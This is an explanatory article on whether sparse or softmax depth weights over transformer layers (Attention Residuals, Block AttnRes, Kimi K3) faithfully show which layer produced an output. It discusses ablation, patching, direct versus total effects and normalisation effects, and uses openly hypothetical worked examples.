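# Does sparse attention over transformer layers show which depth produced an output?

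## What would it mean for a layer's weight to explain an output?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, processes text in a stack of layers, each of which works on what the layers below it produced. In most transformers, the output of every layer enters the later ones at full strength. Some recent designs instead learn a weight for each earlier layer, so that a later layer can draw heavily on one depth and hardly at all on another. A designer can also make the weights sparse, so that many are exactly zero and the later layer uses only a few of the earlier ones. Anyone running the model can print these weights, but whether they show where in the model an answer came from is a question about causes.

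### From text to a prediction

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, the embedding. Every layer then has two sublayers. An attention sublayer moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP) works on each position by itself. Neither overwrites the vector it works on: each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. After $L$ layers it is simply

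$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of layer $l$'s attention sublayer and MLP. In this vocabulary a sublayer "reads" the stream when it takes the stream as input, and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Because of the exponential, the same change in a logit can change a probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by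 40, depending on the starting level. Researchers therefore tend to measure changes in logits or in log-probability, the logarithm of the probability. With natural logarithms, a fall of 1 in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7.

Multiplying the sum above by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so one can compute what each sublayer by itself adds to the logit of a given word. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It is exact only if one holds fixed a normalisation step that rescales the final vector.

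An attention sublayer runs several attention heads in parallel and adds their outputs together. Each head scores the current position and every earlier one for relevance to the current token, then passes the scores through the same softmax function to get weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a weight can be tiny but never zero.

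Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, apply this weighted average to depth. Each sublayer receives a softmax-weighted mix of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum, and the learned weights change with the input. A depth weight is the weight that one sublayer gives to one earlier output. In an ordinary transformer, researchers have to run experiments to work out which layers fed which. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, asks whether they can read this directly from depth weights instead.

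### What "it came from layer 12" asserts

Take a model with depth weights and the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model answers "Rome". Suppose that the last sublayer gave layer 12 a weight of 0.6 and spread the remaining 0.4 over some twenty other layers. An observer concludes that the answer came from layer 12. This is an attribution, an assignment of credit for an output to a part of the model, and it could mean any of three things:

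1. A later sublayer read layer 12.
2. Layer 12 holds information about where the Colosseum is, in a form the model could use.
3. Without layer 12, the output would have been different.

The weight of 0.6 is enough to establish that the sublayer read layer 12, because the model multiplied layer 12's output by 0.6 and added the product to the weighted sum. But the weight would be the same whether that output had to do with Rome, English grammar or nothing in particular.

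To find out what the vector holds, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes on a given input). If a probe can predict the landmark's city from layer 12 alone, that layer contains the information in some form. Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for caution. A probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the layer, so some researchers train a second probe on randomised data for comparison. Even a highly accurate probe shows only a correlation between activations and labels, which is not evidence that the model uses the information the probe found.

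The claim that the output depends on layer 12 means that the output would change without layer 12's contribution, so testing it requires running the model with that contribution removed. The result can contradict the weight in either direction. Layer 9 may already have supplied everything needed for "Rome", with layer 12 merely repeating it. Removing layer 12 then changes nothing, even though it holds the information and a later sublayer read it. Or layer 4 may be where the model first represents the Colosseum as a landmark, with layers 5 to 12 building on that. The model then can't produce the answer without layer 4, even though the last sublayer may give that layer almost no weight.

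The word "different" is also ambiguous. Layer 12 might raise the logit of every city by the same amount. Removing it would then lower the log-probability of "Rome", because words like "ruins" would become more likely, but it wouldn't change the difference between the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda mostly prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong one, since this cancels any effect that raises both equally. They add that this difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, so they recommend looking at each logit separately too.

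### Faithful and plausible readings

An attribution that correctly describes the model is usually called "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an interpretation's faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model", from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An interpretation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of that prediction. A convincing but wrong explanation leaves the judge worse off than one that looks like nonsense.

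Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings apply to depth weights. First, people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Second, showing that an explanation helps users does not show that it is faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight would misrepresent its reasoning. A sensible-looking pattern of depth weights, such as early layers for spelling and late ones for facts, is therefore very weak evidence that the weights explain the output.

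Jacovi and Goldberg's other warning is that a model's reputation for being interpretable by design should be checked. Their example was attention, which had that reputation before it came under doubt. Depth weights have the same appeal because they are part of the computation, not estimated afterwards. They show that a sublayer read a layer, but not that the output depended on that layer.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test called erasure, which researchers use to check heat-maps over the words of an input. Erasing the words that the heat-map marks as most relevant should change the decision, and erasing the least relevant ones should not. The equivalent test for depth is that removing high-weight layers should change the output and removing low-weight layers should not. The test relies on the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing, that the parts a heat-map scores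 contribute independently of each other. Words in a sentence might come close to satisfying this assumption, but layers do not, since each one computes its output from those before it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging faithfulness as pass or fail. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded notion and adds that the check must be able to refute the explanation, which requires testing some of the explanation's predictions against the model's behaviour under intervention.

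### Ablation, patching, and direct and total effects

Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output and measuring how the prediction changes. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on some other input. The choice matters because zeros put the transformer in a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage may reflect that unfamiliar state more than the component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

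Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input chosen to differ in a single respect. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of such techniques for non-experts, explains it with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks.

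Patching has the advantage of being narrower than ablation. Ablating layer 12 removes everything it contributed, including anything related to the sentence being in English or about a place. Patching lets one choose what to vary. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where the model processes the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark.

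A layer can carry relevant information even if replacing its activation leaves the output unchanged, so *PatchLens* is too quick to infer from an unchanged output that the information was encoded elsewhere. Two simple cases in Heimersheim and Nanda's guide show this. If an answer needs layers 9 and 12 together, inserting the right activation into layer 12 alone will not restore the answer, although layer 12 carries part of what is needed. If either layer is enough by itself, inserting the right activation into one of them restores the answer, but corrupting one of them in an otherwise intact run does not change it. Inserting good activations into a bad run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, and inserting bad activations into a good run tests whether the good ones were necessary. A researcher who runs only one of these experiments can miss a layer that matters.

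There remains the question of how far an intervention may spread. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the definitions. The total effect of a layer is the change in the output when one alters the layer's output and lets everything downstream recompute. The direct effect is the change when one alters the layer's output and holds every other component at its original value. If $Y$ is the logit of interest, $Z$ the layer's output with altered value $z'$, and $M$ all the other components with original values $m$, then

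$$\text{total} = Y(Z = z') - Y, \qquad \text{direct} = Y(Z = z',\, M = m) - Y.$$

In an ordinary transformer, a layer's direct effect is its effect on the logits that doesn't pass through later layers. In a model with depth weights, every later sublayer reads separately from the layers before it, so a layer's effect can be measured through one of these sublayers or through all of them. Path patching isolates a single route by sending the altered activation to only one chosen receiver.

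The two measures can rank the same layers differently. McGrath and colleagues computed both for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. In the very last layers, only the direct effect was sizeable, which makes sense because little comes after them. The measures disagreed over most layers, partly because later layers compensated for the ablated one, which is known as self-repair. A depth weight belongs to one reading site, so at best it tracks the effect through that site, whereas someone who says that "Rome" came from layer 12 usually means the layer's total effect.

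### What auditors stand to gain

People who audit models want to know which parts are responsible for a behaviour, for instance to judge whether a safeguard depends on a single late layer. Interventions can answer that, but they can take many runs. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that testing each head separately takes one evaluation per head, which came to 144 for BERT, an early and small transformer. Kimi K3, an open model that uses Attention Residuals, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the Kimi launch announcement and 93 layers according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Ablating each layer once takes 93 runs per prompt, and testing every pair of an earlier and a later layer takes 4,278. McGrath and colleagues drew replacement activations from 15 alternative prompts because single replacements gave noisy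 results. With 15 replacements per pair, testing the pairs alone would take more than 64,000 runs for one prompt.

The model produces depth weights in a run it performs anyway, so if they were faithful, most of those interventions would be unnecessary. This would save less computation than one would expect from the raw numbers, because researchers already have shortcuts. Ferrando and colleagues describe a gradient-based approximation that estimates the importance of every connection between components from two forward passes and one backward pass, though it misses some effects. Depth weights have to be accurate enough to compete with this approximation as well as with exhaustive testing.

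The weights might also be useful without being fully faithful. Javadov proposes treating them as hypotheses and testing them with interventions. An auditor could ablate only the ten layers with the most weight, but if the decisive layer is among the other 83, none of the ten tests will reveal it.

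## Where do learned weights over layers come from?

A model has learned weights over its layers only if its designers built them in. Some models learn one weight per layer and use it for every input, while others compute new weights for each token. Only weights that change with the input could explain why a model answered "Rome" to a particular prompt.

### Constant weights

Write $v_0$ for the embedding, $v_1, v_2, \dots$ for the outputs of successive sublayers, and $h_t$ for the vector that sublayer $t$ receives. In an ordinary residual stream,

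$$h_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} v_i,$$

so every source has a weight of 1. Nobody concludes from this that all sublayers matter equally, since their outputs differ in size and content. Chen and colleagues have a different complaint about the plain sum. It grows with depth, so each output makes up a smaller and smaller share of it, and training drives the later sublayers towards larger outputs to compensate. A later sublayer also has no way to pick out one earlier output once the model has added it to the rest.

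ELMo, a language model from 2018, combines its layers with learned weights instead. As Chen and colleagues describe it, ELMo learns one scalar per layer, turns the scalars into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the layers' representations. (Researchers have also used mixes like this as probes, to find out which layers hold which information.) DenseFormer, a transformer design from 2024, gives each reading layer its own set of scalars:

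$$h_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i,$$

where training sets each $\alpha_{t,i}$ and nothing changes it afterwards. One could print these numbers as a table, with a row for each reader and a column for each source. The table would be identical for "The Colosseum is in" and for a line of Python. It might reveal something about how the model uses its depth in general, but it cannot tell one output from another.

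### The Attention Residuals computation

Attention Residuals, which Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, make the weights depend on the input. Each sublayer $t$ has a learned vector $w_t$, called its query, with as many coordinates as the source vectors. For every token, the model computes the sublayer's input in four steps:

1. It turns each source into a key with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates: $k_i = v_i \big/ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j v_{i,j}^2}$. (The full operation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant.)
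2. It scores each source by the dot product of query and key, $z_{t,i} = w_t \cdot k_i$.
3. It turns the scores into depth weights with a softmax over the sources, $\alpha_{t,i} = e^{z_{t,i}} / \sum_{j<t} e^{z_{t,j}}$.
4. It mixes the original outputs, without normalising them: $h_t = \sum_{i<t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$.

Suppose three sources score 2, 1 and 0, which gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third source's score rises to 2 on another prompt, the first source's weight falls to 0.42, although neither its output nor its score has changed. A source's weight therefore always depends on the other sources' scores. Chen and colleagues also trained a version with a sigmoid, which weights each source independently, and it did slightly worse.

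Normalising in the first step keeps sources with large outputs from dominating the scores. The fourth step uses the outputs at their original size, so when two sources have equal weight, the one with the larger output still contributes more to the mix.

The model does this computation before every sublayer and once more at the end, where it uses the mix to produce the logits. A model with 24 layers has 48 sublayers, so the last read has 49 sources to weight. A single token has 1,224 depth weights across all the reads, excluding the first, which has only the embedding as a source. "The weight of layer 12" therefore refers to many numbers, one or two from each later read, and they may differ from read to read.

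The query $w_t$ is the same for every input, whereas the query in ordinary token attention depends partly on the current token. In Attention Residuals, the weights vary only because the keys vary: a source gains weight when its output on this token aligns more closely with $w_t$. A high weight therefore shows that the output had a feature that this sublayer gives more weight to on every prompt. Chen and colleagues tried computing queries from the current state, which gave better predictions, but kept the fixed queries because they use fewer computing resources.

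All queries start training as zero vectors. Every score is then zero and every source gets the same weight, so any preference for one depth over another is learned.

### How much do the weights depend on the input?

The same paper compares several variants of a 16-layer model. It calls these comparisons ablations, which here means training a new model with a different design, not removing something from a finished one. It compares the variants by validation loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token in text held back from training, so lower is better.

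| Variant | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residuals | 1.766 |
| DenseFormer | 1.767 |
| Learned constant weights in place of queries and keys | 1.749 |
| Attention Residuals | 1.737 |
| Attention Residuals with input-dependent queries | 1.731 |
| Attention over the last 8 outputs and the embedding only | 1.764 |

Attention Residuals lowered the loss by 0.029 compared with ordinary residuals. Constant weights, which do not respond to the input, achieved 0.017 of that, more than half. This suggests that much of the weighting shown for any one prompt may also reflect a fixed preference for certain depths. It is only a hint, because the models were trained separately and the loss does not measure how much the weights change from token to token. Chen and colleagues cite DenseFormer's failure to improve on ordinary residuals as evidence that input-dependent weights are important. That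 is in tension with their own result for constant weights, which they discuss only as worse than the full method.

### What a block sum hides

Full Attention Residuals have to keep every sublayer's output available to all later ones, which is expensive when a large model runs across many machines. Block AttnRes reduces the number of sources. It divides the sublayers into $N$ consecutive blocks and adds up the outputs within each:

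$$b_n = \sum_{j \in B_n} v_j, \qquad b_0 = v_0,$$

where $B_n$ is the set of sublayers in block $n$. The first sublayer of block $n$ reads a softmax-weighted mix of $b_0, \dots, b_{n-1}$. Each later sublayer in the block has one more source, the partial sum of the outputs that the block has produced so far. Keys, scores and weights work as before, with block sums in place of single outputs. With one sublayer per block this is the full method. With a single block it is nearly an ordinary residual stream, except that the embedding remains a separate source.

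Chen and colleagues found that grouping sublayers into blocks increased the loss only slightly. In the 16-layer model, the loss was 1.746 with blocks of two or four sublayers and 1.748 with blocks of eight. Their largest test model, with 48 billion parameters, had 54 sublayers in nine blocks of six, so each read had at most ten sources.

The loss of detail is more serious for attribution. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) shows that a later read receives a completed block only as a sum, so changes to the block's sublayers that cancel out affect neither the sum nor its score. Every sublayer in the block also gets the same weight. If a block of six sublayers receives a weight of 0.6, all six outputs are multiplied by 0.6, even if one supplied the city's name and the other five handled punctuation.

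Cancellation can mislead in another way. If one sublayer writes a large vector and the next writes almost the opposite, their sum contains little of either. The model computes the block's key from this sum. The block's score may therefore be unlike either score the two outputs would have received separately, and dividing up the block's weight cannot recover those scores.

Weights on the partial sum can be traced a little more precisely. Just after a block begins, the partial sum contains a single output, so the next sublayer's weight on it belongs to that output alone. As the block adds more outputs, the weight applies to their sum and can no longer be traced to one of them.

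### The published weight maps

Chen and colleagues plotted the depth weights of the 16-layer model as heat-maps, for both full Attention Residuals and a version with eight blocks. Each row is a reading sublayer and each column is a source. In both versions, most weight lay on the diagonal, meaning that each sublayer drew most heavily on the output immediately before it. However, layer 4 gave noticeable weight to early sources, and in the block version layers 15 and 16 drew on sources far before them.

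The embedding kept some weight through all the layers, particularly in the reads before attention sublayers. Those reads were also generally broader, whereas the reads before MLPs concentrated on recent outputs. The paper describes this difference as consistent with a division of labour in which attention moves information across layers and MLPs work locally. It also reports depth-wise attention sinks, which are layers that attract high weight whatever the input. The name comes from token attention, where a head often puts much of its weight on the same few tokens regardless of the text.

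A sink makes the weights from a single prompt hard to interpret. If layer 3 receives a weight of 0.3 on every input, then its 0.3 on the Colosseum prompt isn't specific to that prompt. An observer would have to compare each weight with its usual value. Layer 3 could still be important, because the model might need its output on every input.

The maps cannot show how constant the weights are, because each cell is an average over tokens. An average of 0.3 could mean a weight of 0.3 on every token, or 0.9 on a third of the tokens and nearly nothing on the others. The first would be a sink, and the second would be a layer the model uses selectively, which is the kind an auditor hopes to find. Chen and colleagues point to these maps when they mention sinks, but averages alone do not show that a layer's weight stays high whatever the input.

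The report doesn't include a causal test of the maps either. It describes the diagonal as a sign that locality "remains the primary information pathway", but it has no experiment that removes or replaces a source in a trained model, which is the sort of test Javadov proposes. One of its design comparisons gives a reason to doubt the description. When each sublayer could attend only to the last eight outputs and the embedding, the loss was 1.764, compared with 1.766 for ordinary residuals, so nearly all the improvement disappeared. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on access to sources further away, even though most of the weight lies close to the diagonal. The windowed model may have learned quite different weights from the full one, so this doesn't prove that the small distant weights matter, but it does make ignoring them risky.

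Su measured concentration token by token before averaging, which avoids part of the problem. The measure is the effective number of sources,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i\Big).$$

The effective number of sources equals 1 when a single source has all the weight and $k$ when $k$ sources share it equally. If one layer has a weight of 0.6 and twenty others share the remaining 0.4 equally, it is about 6.5. In a 24-layer model with half a billion parameters, the last read of full Attention Residuals had an effective 19 sources out of 49, averaged over a million tokens. With eight blocks, the average was 3.6 out of 9. In the full model, the read nearest the output therefore usually drew on a broad mixture of sources, and "it came from layer 12" would be a poor summary of it even if the weights were perfectly faithful.

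These figures also depend on how many coordinates are used to compute the scores. Su trained versions that compute scores from only the last 64 of the 1,024 coordinates but still mix the complete vectors. The effective number of sources at the last read rose from 19 to 37 in the full version and from 3.6 to 5.5 in the block version. The models with broader weights predicted text slightly better, with losses of 2.960 against 2.972 for the full version and 2.945 against 2.974 for the block version. But breadth did not cause the improvement, because among the full versions with shortened keys, going from 16 coordinates to 512 lowered both the loss and the effective number. Models of nearly equal quality can therefore have weight maps that suggest very different degrees of reliance on particular layers, and a sharp peak may partly result from how the designer built the keys.

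### One weight per layer or several?

Attention Residuals apply the same depth weight to every coordinate of a source, but a later sublayer may need only part of what a layer outputs. The multi-head version therefore splits all vectors into $H$ slices and gives each slice its own query and softmax over the sources. One slice can then draw on layer 4 while another draws on layer 12.

Chen and colleagues got a loss of 1.752 with 16 heads in a block model, compared with 1.746 with one head. They inferred that "when a layer's output is relevant, it is relevant as a whole". If that were right, a single number per layer would be a natural way to describe what a sublayer reads. But the losses differ by only 0.006, and 16 was the only multi-head setting compared.

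Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, varied the number of heads and found that 16 was too many. These are their validation losses for models trained mainly on filtered text about science, mathematics and code:

| Parameters | Ordinary residuals | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.970 | 2.969 | 2.996 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.876 | 2.848 | 2.895 |
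| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.759 | 2.754 | 2.825 |

Sixteen heads did worse than one at every size, which agrees with the earlier result. Eight heads did better than one at every size, but the advantage was clear only for the middle model. At 100 million parameters the advantage was 0.001, too small to mean anything in a single training run. Su repeated two configurations with three random seeds each and found that the loss had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002.

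On ordinary web text the advantage was much larger. Multi-head weights beat single weights by 0.010, 0.118 and 0.168 at the three sizes, and at the two larger sizes the single-head model did worse than ordinary residuals. Even 16 heads beat one head on this text at a billion parameters. Luo and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of this comparison that the web-text models started from random queries. Chen and colleagues had warned that queries must start at zero for training to be stable, so the random start could explain some of the single-head model's poor results.

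Luo and colleagues also took the single-head models from the web-text runs, cut each trained query into four slices, and computed the weights that each slice would have produced by itself. They measured how far these differed from the weights the model used with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The average was 0.27 at 100 million parameters and 0.70 at a billion. Random queries of the same length gave only 0.04 and 0.10, so most of the disagreement came from training. The slices are parts of one query trained as a unit, and Luo and colleagues regard the figures as an upper bound on how much independent heads would disagree.

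The "as a whole" claim looks too strong. Sixteen heads may fail because they split up features that belong together, and a few larger groups of features could still need different depths. In a single-head model, the printed weight is exactly what the model applied to every coordinate, but it may be a compromise between groups of features that need different layers. A multi-head model has several weights for each source. In the trained billion-parameter model, individual heads' weights differed from the average across heads by as much as 0.28, so printing only the average could hide a layer that one head weighted heavily.

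### Depth weights in Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Block AttnRes, so depth weights are no longer confined to small experiments. Kimi announced the model in July 2026 and released the parameters on 27 July, according to Raschka. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore run it and print its depth weights.

K3's weights would be a coarse guide to depth. Su reports that K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a block size of 12 from the model's configuration file. That makes seven blocks of 12 layers and a last one of nine. A full block merges the outputs of 24 sublayers into one vector with one weight, and a read has at most nine sources, including the embedding. In most later reads, the weights therefore can't distinguish layer 12 from layers 1 to 11. An auditor who wanted to know whether a safeguard depends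 on one late layer would still need interventions to search within the block.

Su analysed K3's 186 active depth queries and found that on average 45.5% of their coordinates were exactly zero. Almost all of these zeros arise because the released code multiplies very small numbers at limited precision. In a more precise calculation, only 87 of about 1.3 million coordinates were zero. The depth weights come from a softmax, which makes them dense by design, so zeros in the query vectors are not evidence that K3 uses sparse weights over depth.

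Other models may not produce such weights directly. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes designs that keep each earlier output separately, as Attention Residuals do, from designs that write all outputs into a shared store of fixed size. One shared-store design, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), maintains several parallel residual streams and mixes them at each layer. Chen and colleagues show that one can still calculate the effective weight of an earlier output in mHC by multiplying all the mixing matrices between the layer that wrote it and the layer that reads it. *Depth Memory* proposes another shared store, a matrix that each layer updates and queries. Models with this matrix predicted text better than both mHC and Attention Residuals at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Designers who adopt it for that reason will give up the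 separate softmax weight for each earlier output.

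## What does a layer's weight leave out?

An earlier output's effect on the prediction depends on its depth weight, the vector that the model multiplies by that weight, and what later layers do with the result. A small example with made-up numbers shows how much the effect can differ from what the weight alone would suggest.

### From weight to contribution

Write the mix as $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the output of source $i$ and $a_i$ is its depth weight. The next component responds to some directions in this mix and ignores others. A neuron in an MLP, for example, takes the dot product of its input with a fixed vector, and a logit is also a dot product. Call the fixed vector $u$ and the resulting number, $u \cdot h$, the readout. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

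$$u \cdot h = \sum_i a_i\,(u \cdot v_i) = \sum_i a_i\, \lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v_i \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $u$ and $v_i$. Source $i$ contributes $a_i (u \cdot v_i)$ to the readout. A long vector can contribute a lot with a small weight, and a vector at right angles to $u$ contributes nothing with any weight. A contribution can also be negative, whereas a softmax weight never is.

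Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, and the second measures how strongly the model favours "Rome" over "Paris". Then $u = (0, 1)$. Three sources, A, B and C, feed the mix:

| Source | Weight | Output | Contribution to the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | (1, 1) | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | (−3, 9) | 0.9 |

The contributions are in the reverse order of the weights. Someone reading the weights would conclude that "Rome" came from A, although A's output does not affect the choice between the two cities.

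Attention Residuals can produce exactly these weights with a query of (0.66, −0.42). A source's score depends on how well its normalised output lines up with the query, and its contribution depends on how well the output lines up with $u$. Nothing in the design makes the two agree. Because the keys are normalised, the output's length does not affect the score. If C's output were ten times as long, its weight would still be 0.1, but its contribution would be 9.

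The weights do rank the sources correctly for another readout, $u' = (1, 0)$, where the contributions are 1.2, 0.3 and −0.3. But a sublayer reads its mix along thousands of directions, and a single-head model has only one weight per source for all of them. These weights can't rank the sources correctly for every direction, so whether they are faithful depends on the readout.

### Normalisation makes the sources interact

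The next sublayer first applies RMSNorm to the mix, dividing it by the root mean square (RMS) of its coordinates. The mix in the example is (1.2, 1.2) and its RMS is 1.2, so the normalised vector is (1, 1) and the readout is 1. Removing one source at a time, with the other outputs unchanged, gives:

| Source removed | Remaining mix | RMS | Readout after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.2, 1.2) | 1.20 | 1.00 |
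| A | (0, 1.2) | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| B | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| C | (1.5, 0.3) | 1.08 | 0.28 |

Removing A raises the readout by 41%, even though A contributes nothing along $u$. A had lengthened the mix in a direction perpendicular to $u$, so RMSNorm was dividing the part about "Rome" by a larger number. B contributed a quarter of the original readout, but removing it changes nothing. Its output points the same way as the whole mix, so removing it shortens the mix without changing its direction, and RMSNorm restores the length. Only C's removal changes the readout by roughly as much as its contribution would suggest.

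Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one, as would happen if the experimenter masked a source out of the softmax, doesn't change the readouts in the table. It multiplies the whole mix by a constant, which RMSNorm divides out.

The final normalisation causes a similar problem in real models. Oskin (2026) explains in *Through the Looking Glass* that removing components shrinks the final vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits inflate together. A fall in the right answer's logit therefore combines the effect of the removal itself with the effect of this rescaling. To address this, Oskin measures the margin, the logit of the predicted token minus that of its strongest competitor. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the raw logit and the margin typically disagreed in 39% of cases about whether a removal had helped or hurt the prediction.

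The margin is the better measure, but it solves only part of the problem. It cancels any equal shift in all the logits, while a change of scale multiplies the margin too. The readout in the example is already a difference between two logits, and it still rose from 1 to 1.41.

### Effects through other layers

The table shows direct effects because the other sources' outputs have stayed fixed so far. But C may come from a layer that reads A. If removing A makes this layer write (9, 0) instead of (−3, 9), the mix becomes $0.3\,(1,1) + 0.1\,(9,0) = (1.2, 0.3)$ and the readout falls to 0.34.

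Removing A has a direct effect of +0.41 and a total effect of −0.66. The answer depends heavily on A, but someone who measured only this reading site would conclude that A works against "Rome". We cannot infer either effect from A's weight of 0.6.

This calculation keeps the ratio of C's weight to B's at 0.1 to 0.3, but in Attention Residuals the weights would change too. The vector (9, 0) points in the same direction as A's output, (2, 0), so after normalisation the two have the same key and get the same score. C would therefore get A's old score, giving it twice B's weight instead of a third of it, and the readout would fall to 0.07. A source can affect the output by changing how much weight other sources get, and the weights from the original run don't show this effect.

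Oskin measured how strongly components depend on earlier ones in a 12-layer model with GPT-2's architecture, where a component is a single MLP neuron or a single channel (coordinate) of an attention head. Removing the eight earlier components that supplied most of a neuron's input cut its activation to about a third of its original value, whereas removing eight random earlier ones left it practically unchanged.

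Oskin traced how a model predicts "have" after the text "When everything is going well then you just". Of the small set of components that Oskin found sufficient to produce this word, only an attention channel in layer 1 changes the prediction when removed from the intact model. This channel feeds a neuron in layer 10, which feeds a neuron in layer 11 that promotes "have" more strongly than any other token. Attributing the prediction to layer 11 correctly describes the last step of this route but leaves out the layer 1 channel that the prediction depended on.

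### Weighting by vector length

The simplest fix is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this for attention over tokens. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of transformed token vectors, $\sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$, where $f$ combines two of the head's matrices. They measured the length of each term, $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of $\alpha_j$ alone.

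Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put remarkably large weights on the token that separates two passages, and that changing these weights barely affected the model's predictions. The vectors' lengths explained why. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, and the separator added very little despite its high weight. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

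The length of a vector can also carry information that the weights lack. In BERT, rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT was reducing the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, not by giving them less attention weight.

The correction matters more for some tokens than for others. On average, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head was 22% of their mean, so the weight alone was a reasonable approximation for many tokens. The serious errors were concentrated on tokens such as the separator. The obvious place to look for the same pattern is in the depth-wise sinks that Chen and colleagues reported, which are layers with high weight on every input. These layers may have short vectors despite their high weight, or they may contribute a lot on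 every input. Printing $\lVert a_i v_i \rVert$ next to $a_i$ would help distinguish these cases, and it adds almost no computation because the model computes both quantities anyway.

Kobayashi and colleagues also showed that their measure identifies corresponding German and English words in a translation model more accurately than the weights do. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test scores agreement with alignments made by people, which measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

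Taking length into account does not solve the problem in the worked example. The weighted lengths are 1.20 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.95 for C. C moves from last to second, but A stays first because a vector's length does not depend on whether it points along $u$.

ALTI, a 2022 method for tracing information between tokens, partly accounts for direction. It subtracts each source's weighted output from the mix and measures how much smaller the mix becomes, where size is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. It counts negative results as zero and scales the scores to sum to one. The mix in the example has size 2.4. Subtracting A leaves 1.2, while subtracting B or C leaves 1.8, so A gets a share of 50% and the others get 25% each. ALTI compares each source with the whole mix, and A makes up much of that mix. As Oskin points out, the scores also cannot be negative, so a source that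 works against the answer gets zero at worst.

### Following one logit

Direct logit attribution uses the direction that matters for a particular answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the calculation for an ordinary transformer. With depth weights at the final read, each source's term simply gains the factor $a_i$:

$$c_i = a_i\, \frac{(\gamma \odot v_i) \cdot W_U[X]}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}.$$

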